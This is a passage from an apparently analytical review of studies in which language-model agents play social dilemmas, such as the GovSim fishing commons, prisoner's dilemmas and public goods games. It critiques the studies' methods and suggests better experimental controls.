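| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The often-quoted 53.3% for GPT-4o is therefore an average of three very different results. The payoffs are the same in all three versions, so much of the difference must come from the story around them. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because the agent has to track only fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass. But Claude 3 Opus did better on the pasture than on the lake.

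GPT-4o also caught few fish while achieving its perfect record on the lake, about 71 tons per agent over the year, or just under 6 tons a month. The rules in the prompt include a worked example in which five fishermen take 30 tons in total, or 6 tons each, and the lake refills completely. The match may be a coincidence, and GPT-4-turbo caught 109 tons with the same example in its prompt. But an example of a sustainable catch is a hint, and a researcher can test its influence by replacing it with one in which the group takes 60 tons and the stock shrinks.

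To measure the effect of talk, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four models with survival rates above 10%. Over-usage was about 21 percentage points lower with talk than without, but this figure relies on the faulty score and would exaggerate the benefit if the fault affected only runs with talk. Survival time doesn't have this problem, and it was about one month longer on average with talk, a difference that was not statistically significant. Talk also had opposite effects in different runs. GPT-4o agents kept the river usable for 9.2 months with talk and 2.4 without, while Qwen-110B agents kept the lake usable for 6.6 months with talk and 10.2 without. GPT-4-turbo sorted the remarks into categories and classified most as negotiation and only 1% as excuses and punishment.

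When the agents talk matters too, because they make their first catch before their first conversation. Most of the weaker models emptied the resource in that first month, so talking afterward could not have saved it. A test of whether agents can negotiate a limit should let them talk before anyone fishes.

In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing before a newcomer joined. The newcomer's prompt told it to make money and not to care whether the lake had fish in the future. The average survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. Every lake run still survived, but every pasture and river run failed. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in month 4 and cut back after the others objected. The newcomer was not the only change, because the original agents' prompts also had a new line saying that they cared about their village and its people.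 A fairer comparison would give the same line to a group with no newcomer.

### A sentence that supplies the answer

Piatti and colleagues also tried to improve the results with universalization, an idea from moral philosophy that means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added one sentence to each agent's memory. In the lake scenario, agents read that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink". The program recalculated F each month, and F was 10 when the lake was full.

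Across the models, the sentence raised average survival time by four months and each agent's total catch by 29 tons. Llama-3-70B went from emptying the lake in the first month to surviving all 12 months in every run, and did the same on the river. On the pasture, where the sentence was worded more awkwardly, its runs still collapsed in the first month.

Runs with this sentence don't count as unprompted cooperation. The sentence doesn't order agents to hold back, but it gives them the largest catch that is safe if everyone takes it, which is most of what they would otherwise have to work out and agree on. It answers the universalizing question for them instead of prompting them to consider it. An agent that simply repeats the only number it was given will look as if it is carefully conserving the lake's fish.

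A researcher could split the sentence in two to find out which part helps. One group of agents would get only the question "What would happen if everyone caught as much as you?", and another would get the number with no mention of everyone. A third group could get the full sentence with a false value of F, such as 14. If those agents catch 14 tons each, they are following the number rather than reasoning about the lake.

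### A reproduction with new models and mixed groups

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiments with eight of the original models and added four newer ones. Each setting was run only three times to save computing time. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again survived every run, and the smaller models again failed within two months. Three successes out of three is weak evidence of reliability, since a model with a 50% chance of surviving each run would survive all three one time in eight.

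Of the new models, DeepSeek-V3 survived every run and caught 119 of a possible 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but with the universalization sentence it survived every run and caught exactly 120 tons. One would expect this exact result if the agents were copying the number they had been given.

In the mixed groups, GPT-4o-mini shared the lake with stronger models.

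| Group | Average months survived | Runs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | All |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | None |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | None |

Curvo and colleagues emphasise that the weaker agents changed their behaviour. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to stick to 10 after a DeepSeek-V3 agent suggested a limit. Just as important, the last row of the table shows that GPT-4-turbo managed the lake perfectly in self-play but failed in every run with a single weaker agent.

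Prompts in Japanese made little difference to survival. DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 and GPT-4o-mini lasted one. Curvo and colleagues report no significant change in behaviour, but DeepSeek-V3's catch fell from 119 tons per agent to 86, a drop that survival times alone don't show.

Curvo and colleagues also reversed the task. Agents shared a house in which rubbish piled up, and each chose how much to remove at a personal sacrifice. Most models that had destroyed the lake, including GPT-4o-mini, kept the house liveable for all 12 months. They attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. A simpler possibility is that the agents tend to name large numbers, which would empty a lake and clean a house without any weighing of gains or losses. Agents also discussed taking turns with the rubbish, which they never did with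 the fish, so they may have drawn on familiar ideas about household chores.

### Models from 2026

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest thing to an update. Rehm ran the lake simulation five times with each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B. He added a rule that every agent needs 7 tons of fish a month, from its catch or its savings, and leaves the game permanently if it falls short. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, which is enough for all five agents, who need 35 in total. The lake lasted 12 months in 72.5% of runs, and in 52.5% of runs it did so without any agent starving.

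Failure was therefore still common even on a lake with plenty of fish. The figures can't be compared directly with those from 2024, because the need to eat changes the game and several of the eight models are the small, cheap versions in their families. The strongest models of 2026 may do better.

Rehm mainly wanted to know whether agents could govern themselves. In some runs they could write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. On the full lake, this raised the share of runs with no starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, laws barely helped. The agents often proposed expelling a member but almost always voted it down. Rehm then replayed the vote on one expulsion law with different previews. The law passed 8% of the time when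 the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would take effect only in a later crisis.

Small changes of wording still matter with newer models. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a few lines about how the agents regarded one another to GovSim prompts. They used four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. In groups of three, lines describing good relations usually led to better care of the lake than lines describing bad ones. Lines describing every relation as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with a prompt that left relations out. Adding "neutral" text is therefore not equivalent to adding nothing, and a study needs both controls.

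None of these figures has a human baseline. Piatti and colleagues name human players as a next step, but none of the later GovSim studies described here includes them. A survival rate of 53.3% or 72.5% may be better or worse than people would achieve under the same rules.

### Poor forecasting or unwillingness

An agent may empty the lake because it doesn't care about the others or because it doesn't realise what its catch will do. Piatti and colleagues favour the second explanation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study in which one agent may take everything left in a shared pool, repeats that explanation. The evidence comes from short tests in which models answered 150 questions of each type about the simulation. Models that could calculate the sustainable limit tended to survive longer.

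This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Stronger models are better at most things, so many other abilities would also correlate with survival. The best predictor was a test that asked the model to choose a catch on its own, but its prompt is almost the same as the one for the first month of the game. That result shows that models that overfish when asked once also overfish in the simulation.

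The forecasting explanation fits Llama-3-70B less well. When told to assume that everyone caught the same amount, the model calculated the lake's limit correctly every time. When asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount in 4% of cases. Yet it managed the lake successfully once the universalization sentence was added, even though that sentence contained a number it could already work out. Poor forecasting may still have contributed, since the model predicted the next month's stock correctly only 16% of the time. But an inability to calculate the limit can't be the whole explanation. The model may not have done the calculation unless prompted, or may have done it and chosen to catch more anyway.

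A third possibility is distrust: an agent that understands the lake and would happily share it may still overfish because it expects the others to. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 games of each of the three versions of GovSim with Qwen3.5 agents that could not talk. Agents that reasoned about the situation and then acted survived for an average of 27% of the 12 months. When agents also predicted one another's next actions before choosing, the average was 32%, 47% or 16%, depending on the prediction method. By the researchers' explanation, an agent that predicts others will harvest has a reason to harvest first. Predicting other agents can therefore make a group do worse, although better forecasts of the fish should help it.

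Their own method raised survival to 85%. It told agents to work out whether the task required dividing a resource and then to take their share. The result therefore shows that the model can manage the resource with guidance, but not that it would do so unprompted.

Before looking for the cause of a collapse, a researcher should check that the group could have avoided it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares agents' use of a shared energy supply with two calculated benchmarks. One is the plan of a single manager acting for everybody, which shows whether the supply could have lasted. The other is what users would do without cooperating. On Rehm's harshest lake, fishing alone can't feed five agents, so a collapse there doesn't necessarily mean that they lacked foresight or goodwill.

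If success was possible, the most informative control is to give one agent a lake of its own. A lake that starts with 20 tons of fish and doubles its stock each month, up to 20 tons, allows the same best catch of 10 tons a month without any competitors. Fish and colleagues ran an equivalent control by testing whether a model could find the best price in a market without a rival. An agent that empties its own lake has a problem with forecasting or patience, so its behaviour in a group is weak evidence about cooperation. If it looks after its own lake but helps to destroy a shared one, the cause is how it deals with the others.

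As a second check, the program can show the agents a forecast before each choice, listing next month's stock for total catches from 0 to 100 tons without marking any as safe. Unlike the universalization sentence, the forecast gives the agents the results of the arithmetic but leaves them to choose a limit, so if they still empty the lake, poor arithmetic is not the reason.

To separate distrust from unwillingness, the researcher can replace the other four agents with programs that always do their share to refill the lake, and tell the remaining agent so in the prompt. Whenever the stock is above 50 tons, each program takes a fifth of the excess. An agent that matches them gets 10 tons a month. If it takes 20 tons every month instead, the programs cut their catches to about 3 tons each and the stock settles at about 67 tons. The lake survives in both cases, so the researcher would have to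 look at individual catches, rather than the survival rate, to detect an agent that relies on the others' restraint.

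## Choosing the model, memory and reasoning settings

The choice of agent can change a result as much as the choice of game. Three studies put Meta's Llama 3.3 70B into social dilemmas. In one, it gave more to a common pool than any other model tested. In another, it cooperated in nearly every round of a long prisoner's dilemma. In the third, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22% after its opponent defected. The studies differed in the length of the game, the opponents, the agent's memory and the goal in the prompt. Any of these could explain the different results, so the cooperation rates can't be attributed to the model alone.

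### Repeated games with early models

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 nearly always cooperated when the program always did, but otherwise cooperated less than 30% of the time. Llama 2 mostly defected when the program seldom cooperated, and switched to cooperation once the program cooperated about two thirds of the time. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually and never reached full cooperation.

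The results show that these models responded to a friendly record, but not that they had worked out how to score well. A random program ignores what its opponent does, so defecting earns more in every round, no matter how friendly the program is. The researchers, however, take the rise in cooperation as a sign of at least minimal strategy.

Fontana and colleagues tested whether the models understood the game before trusting their choices, which is worth copying. They asked the models about the rules, past rounds and current scores, and accuracy was 80% to 100% on most questions. With an earlier prompt that left out the running totals, Llama 2 did much worse on questions that required adding up results from past rounds.

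Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) is the other common baseline. Liu and colleagues summarise it as finding that models could cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection. Early studies of this kind typically ran for ten rounds or fewer. In Fontana and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 took five to ten rounds to settle into defecting against a program that always defected, so a short game may end before behaviour stabilises.

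### Comparing providers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven developers. Its ten cooperation games include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most of the ten run for ten rounds, with the length stated in the prompt. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across the models. The models differed much less in coordination games, where their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

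| Model | Cooperation rate | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning | 39–40% | Models and programs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | Programs only |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Models and programs |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Models and programs |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Models and programs |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Models and programs |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | Programs only |
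| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | Models and programs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | Models and programs |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | Models and programs |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | Programs only |

The choice of opponents matters because many models copy their opponents' moves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. This is close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then repeating the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, a perfect tit-for-tat player cooperates 100% of the time with a program that always cooperates and 10% of the time with one that always defects, so its average cooperation rate depends entirely on which programs the researcher includes.

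Anthropic's large models cooperated about 30 points more than its small ones, which the study attributes to capacity. But the small models all played against both other models and programs, while the large ones all played only against programs, in a single trial per combination, so the gap could come from the difference in opponents.

Comparisons among models that faced the same opponents hold up better. Cooperation fell sharply over three generations of OpenAI's Mini models and rose sharply over three generations of Google's Flash models. A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would see its agent's defection rate nearly double, from 50% to 94%. (The study gives a 33-fold increase in defection, but 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.)

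The averages also don't show when models cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, which the study interprets as cooperation for its own sake. But Opus could also reach 57% without treating the last round differently. With the reply rates above, it would do so if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. To check for a last-round effect, a researcher should look only at games where the opponent cooperated in the previous round.

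Rankings can also change with the method. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) prompted four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for 1,000-round prisoner's dilemmas, so the study does not test unprompted cooperation. A simulation then let successful types multiply in a population of 12 until one type remained. GPT-5.4 Mini looked like the most cooperative model because aggressive strategies took over in only 2% of its runs with the standard prompt, but it defected every time in the one-round games described below. Its aggressive strategies lost because they almost never cooperated, even with each other, and so earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones.

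Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, ran the same simulation with four Chinese models. Aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the Chinese and Western averages were both 5%. One model translated all the written strategies into code. With a different translator, cooperative strategies won most often in nine of twelve cases instead of six, so the choice of translator can affect the count even though the translator doesn't play the game.

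Because of these differences, results from one model are weak evidence for a claim about "language models" in general. A thousand runs give a more precise estimate for that model, but its successor may behave in the opposite way. A designer making a general claim should test models from several developers and at least two generations against the same opponents, and report each model's exact version, temperature, number of runs and cooperation rate against each opponent. The prompt language should also stay fixed unless it is part of the test. Huynh and colleagues used English and Vietnamese and found that language sometimes mattered as much as the model did.

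### How many rounds the agents remember

Liu and colleagues tested seven openly available models in self-play, giving them records of 0 to 80 past rounds. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains 2 and the other loses 2. Cooperation means naming 5. In the trust game, one player chooses whether to invest and the other chooses whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

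The table gives cooperation rates with 2 and then 80 rounds of memory.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100% | 74 → 53% | 70 → 35% | 51 → 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21% | 44 → 5% | 42 → 3% | 29 → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100% | 75 → 4% | 93 → 13% | 93 → 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 51 → 7% |
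| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100% | 83 → 46% | 99 → 100% | 45 → 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85% | 75 → 50% | 25 → 17% | 38 → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100% | 99 → 98% | 89 → 8% | 98 → 98% |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations as examples of a "memory curse". Only two of the 18 are in the prisoner's dilemma, so a study that used only that game would have found little harm from long memory. Some memory clearly helps. With no memory, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 3% to 82%, and with one round of memory it was at least 99% for every model.

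The size of the fall varies too. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell only three points in the trust game. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's fall in the traveller's dilemma is milder than its cooperation rate suggests, because the rate counts only the best number and its agents had mostly moved to the next best. With 80 rounds of memory, they still earned about 3.96 points per round, almost exactly what two players get if both name 4. Reporting payoffs alongside cooperation rates would show this.

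According to Liu and colleagues, a long record hurts cooperation by changing how the agents reason. One retaliation stays in an 80-round record for 80 rounds, so the prompt fills with defections and the agents write less about future gains. As memory grew, words about trust and cooperation became rarer, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. Word counts alone can't establish the cause, because agents also write less about cooperation once they have stopped cooperating.

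Two interventions provide better evidence. In the trust game, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest few with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the length of the prompt cannot be the main cause of the decline. They also trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training data. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Training another copy on equally cooperative examples without the forward-looking language would help to show whether the reasoning made a difference.

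More memory can also make a model cooperate when it gains nothing by doing so. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play against a program that always defected. When the model was shown only the last ten rounds, it soon began to defect and kept doing so. With the full history, it drifted back to cooperating and did so almost constantly after round 50. The researchers suspect that the model was biased towards cooperation and made poor use of long prompts. They used ten rounds for all their other tests because that setting produced the expected behaviour. This is a reasonable way to find a setting the model can handle, but it also removes some of the model's mistakes from the results.

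A designer should keep the form of the record of past rounds constant (a full list, a summary or the agent's own notes) and vary its length from zero to the length the agent would have in deployment. The results should include each run as well as the average. In the traveller's dilemma with 40 rounds of memory, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs. This is consistent with nearly constant cooperation in one run and almost none in the other two.

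### Whether the agents reason first

A researcher can ask any model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to do so at length by default. *Corrupted by Reasoning* compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in a public goods game with rewards and punishments.

Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joins one of two groups, only one of which allows sanctions. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute, and the program multiplies each group's pool by 1.6 and shares it among that group's members. Members of the sanctioning group receive 20 more tokens, which they can spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three. The agents can't talk, and the program shuffles their identities every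 round.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to give 15 or more | Decisions to give 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% |
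| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% |

The reasoning models (the o1 and o3-mini models) all contributed less than every ordinary model. The study's explanation is that reasoning leads them to strategies that are rational for the individual but harm the group. Free-riding isn't always rational here, though. If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, one that keeps its 20 tokens is about 15 tokens better off before sanctions, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token punishing it. A selfish agent should therefore contribute if it expects to be punished and free-ride if it doesn't.

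The averages for o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort are almost the same, but o1-preview gave either a lot or very little in 95% of cases, whereas o3-mini nearly always gave a middling amount. The evidence for o1-preview is also thin, because its percentages all fit a total of 105 decisions, the number in one game.

All the reasoning models in this comparison came from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones came from three developers, so training and provider could account for some of the gap. Changing the amount of reasoning within one model avoids this problem, but such comparisons disagree:

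- More effort made o3-mini contribute more, although its agents also punished more, and their average payoff per round fell from 43.7 tokens to 37.0.
- In the 25-model comparison, extended reasoning changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by two points at most.
- Liu and colleagues' models cooperated much less in a prisoner's dilemma without memory when they had to write out their reasoning. On a scale where mutual defection pays 100 and mutual cooperation 200, the seven models earned 178 to 200 without reasoning and 100 to 167 with it.

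Liu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning generally makes the memory curse worse. In their most striking example, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of memory cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game without reasoning and 7% with it. But they chose the game with the largest drop for each model, and their payoff tables include cases where reasoning raised payoffs. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B earned the mutual-defection payoff of 1.00 without reasoning and about 1.3 with it at most memory lengths. With three rounds of memory, however, Gemma's no-reasoning payoff jumps to 1.38, the same as with reasoning, and then returns to 1.00 at five rounds. Several other models have similar jumps at the same point, so the researchers may have mixed up some runs.

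Among newer models, reasoning and ordinary models no longer differ much in one-round games, because both defect. Tewolde and colleagues found that all five of the newer models they tested defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. The researchers speculate that ordinary models now defect because developers train them on text written by reasoning models.

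The prompt may also be partly responsible. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, while *Corrupted by Reasoning* deliberately gave no goal. Neither Tewolde and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues repeated the game with sanctions, so their results don't show how newer models would behave in it. Repeating that game with and without the instruction to maximise points would be a useful test.

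A designer should keep the goal the same and switch reasoning on and off within one model. They should also report whether the reasoning came from training or from the prompt, how much the model could write, and how the choices were distributed.

### What agents know about their partners

Copies of a model tend to make similar choices, and an agent that knows this has an unusual reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told agents how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They tested nine models and took ten samples for each decision.

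With no mention of similarity, the eight newer models almost always defected. When it was mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 always defected at 0% similarity and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

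The arithmetic in some of the agents' written reasoning explains where the switch happens. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *b* and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one half. If the partner instead makes the opposite choice with probability 1 − *b*, cooperating still earns 2*b* but defecting earns *b* + 3(1 − *b*), so the threshold rises to three quarters.

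Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do. An agent following causal decision theory should ignore that link, because its choice doesn't affect the partner's, and defect even against a perfect copy. Kundu and colleagues found the causal argument in the reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini, among other models.

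The models were much less sensitive to where the number came from. When the prompt attributed it to comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the score as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Claude stopped defecting at the highest scores once the prompt named a benchmark as the source. Much of the effect may therefore come from mentioning similarity rather than from the information the score gives about the partner.

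These results also show why averaging over models can be misleading. At 100% similarity, six of the nine models always cooperated and two never did. The average over all nine would be between 67% and 78%, depending on GPT-4o, and readers could mistake it for a general but imperfect tendency to cooperate. In a market where agents run different models, whether a given pair cooperates depends on which models they run. A histogram or a list of rates for each model would show these differences.

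In an ordinary self-play test, the safest choice is to tell the agents nothing about their partner's identity and to report that they were told nothing. If the test is about similarity, the designer should keep the sentence that introduces the similarity score constant and vary the score, with a missing score and a random score as controls.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues left the agents' goal selfish and changed the rules of the game instead. Using the same four dilemmas as Liu and colleagues, they compared the plain one-round games with four kinds of arrangement:

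- **Repetition:** the same players meet repeatedly and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but see what a new partner did before. In one version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their decision to a mediator whose rules they know in advance.
- **Contracts:** players may agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

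The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on them. A contract can remove the dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player that defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone, so no player risks being exploited by delegating.

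In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column estimates what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best.

| Arrangement | Average over six models | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.32 | not calculated |
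| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these arrangements can support cooperation among selfish players in equilibrium. The simpler version of reputation can do so in a Nash equilibrium, and the others can do so in a strong form of equilibrium. The large differences must therefore come from how well the agents use the arrangements. Reputation was the least effective, and extra information about partners' partners seemed to make it worse. The order of the others is less certain, because the margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap. The order also depends on which models took part. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediation, while both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85.

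In the plain game, switching models removes cooperative ones such as GPT-4o because others exploit them. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperators earn more from one another, so the models that cooperate well take over. These results are calculated from payoffs in matches among six fixed models, so they don't account for a new model designed to exploit the survivors.

Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores alongside these arrangements. Scores based on personality or moral questions recovered about 72% of the possible gain, which ranks them just above mediation. But the comparison favours similarity scores, because Kundu and colleagues tested them only in the prisoner's dilemma, where Tewolde and colleagues' models did best, while the other figures are averages over four games. Scores based on agreement on a test of expert knowledge, where the models often gave different answers,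 recovered less than 2%.

High cooperation under a contract is evidence that agents can recognise and accept a good deal, but it is weak evidence of whether they would cooperate without one. A designer should run the plain game first with the same models and goal, then add one rule at a time. With mediation and contracts, the designer should also record the proposals, the votes and any payments, as well as the final choices. Contracts produced plenty of cooperation, but the models did not share the gains equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56.

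## Checking whether cooperation responds to incentives

It is fairly clear why agents accept a profitable contract, but their cooperation in a plain game has at least four possible explanations. They may have worked out that cooperating benefits them. They may be applying a default, perhaps acquired in training, that stays nearly the same when the incentives change. They may recognise a well-known experiment and play it the way people do or the way textbooks describe. Or they may be following a cue in the prompt, such as a number that looks like the expected answer.

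A single run usually fits all four, but they predict different results once the researcher changes the game.

| Explanation | If cooperating stops paying | If only the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agents worked out that it pays | Cooperation falls | No change |
| Default from training | No change | Little change |
| Recognised experiment | Depends on whether the published results cover the new version | May change if the new text hides the source |
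| Cue in the prompt | No change while the cue is there | Changes when the cue goes |

### Whether gradual change shows learning

Wu and colleagues tried to rule out habit and prior knowledge by pointing to how long cooperation took to develop. They cite the slow rise in prices and the number-guessing game, in which the agents' choices moved closer together with each round of discussion.

Agents that only imitated each other would produce the same curve. The number-guessing agents have 24 messages to read before they choose if they talk for one round, and 72 if they talk for three. Suppose they ignore the payoffs, and in each round half of the agents who haven't yet adopted the most popular number switch to it. The share who haven't switched falls to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth. If the popular number is close to the average, the variance falls at the same rate. De Marzo and colleagues'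 agents had no payoffs and still converged step by step.

The price data have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues point out that the trial-and-error programs in Calvano and colleagues' market also colluded gradually, taking about 2,000 rounds where the language-model agents took 400. But those programs raise prices without realising anything about their rival, so the resemblance is weak support for the claim that the agents came to see the benefit of cooperating.

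An agent that cooperates immediately may be responding to incentives rather than cooperating by default. In a prisoner's dilemma with a 99% chance of another round, an agent that calculates its expected payoff has a reason to cooperate from the start.

A better test is to keep the conversation the same and change the payoffs. In the number-guessing game, the program could reward only the agents whose number nobody else picked. Agents that understand the incentive should then pick different numbers, while agents that imitate one another will still pick similar ones.

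### A game in which contributing can be useless

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs in this way in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using the collective-risk dilemma, a game designed to study how groups deal with climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool, and then all six contributions become public. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, each player keeps whatever it did not contribute. If the pool falls short, all players lose everything they have left with probability *p*. Players never get their contributions back.

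If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected payoff is 40(1 − *p*). Contributing is better for the group when 20 > 40(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one half.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses | Expected payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if everyone contributes 20 |
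|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 36 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 4 | 20 |

At *p* = 0 there is no loss to prevent. Every contributed unit costs the contributor a unit and helps nobody.

A player's best choice depends on what the others do. Contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every risk below certainty, because one player can add only 40 units, too few to reach the target. When *p* is at least one half, everyone contributing 20 is also an equilibrium. A player who drops out saves 20 units but makes the group miss the target, and at *p* = 0.9 can expect to keep only 4. At high risk the game therefore resembles a stag hunt, and a selfish agent should contribute if it expects the others to do the same.

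Contributions are also wasted once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it. Neither a dislike of risk nor concern for the group can justify contributing when the outcome is already settled or when the risk is zero, so Huynh and colleagues treat these two situations as the clearest tests for a default.

They ran 3,950 games with five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their basic prompt was far from neutral. It described the game as a collective-risk social dilemma, called the pool a "climate account" and stated that the group "must" reach 120. It mentioned the equal split twice but never stated the agents' own goal. All four explanations were therefore possible under the basic prompt, and later versions removed some of these features.

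### Similar contributions at every risk

In self-play, each model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels. The table gives the average number of units an agent contributed per game. The last column gives the share of the best possible expected payoff that the agents lost across all eleven levels.

| Model | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 | Games that reached 120 | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
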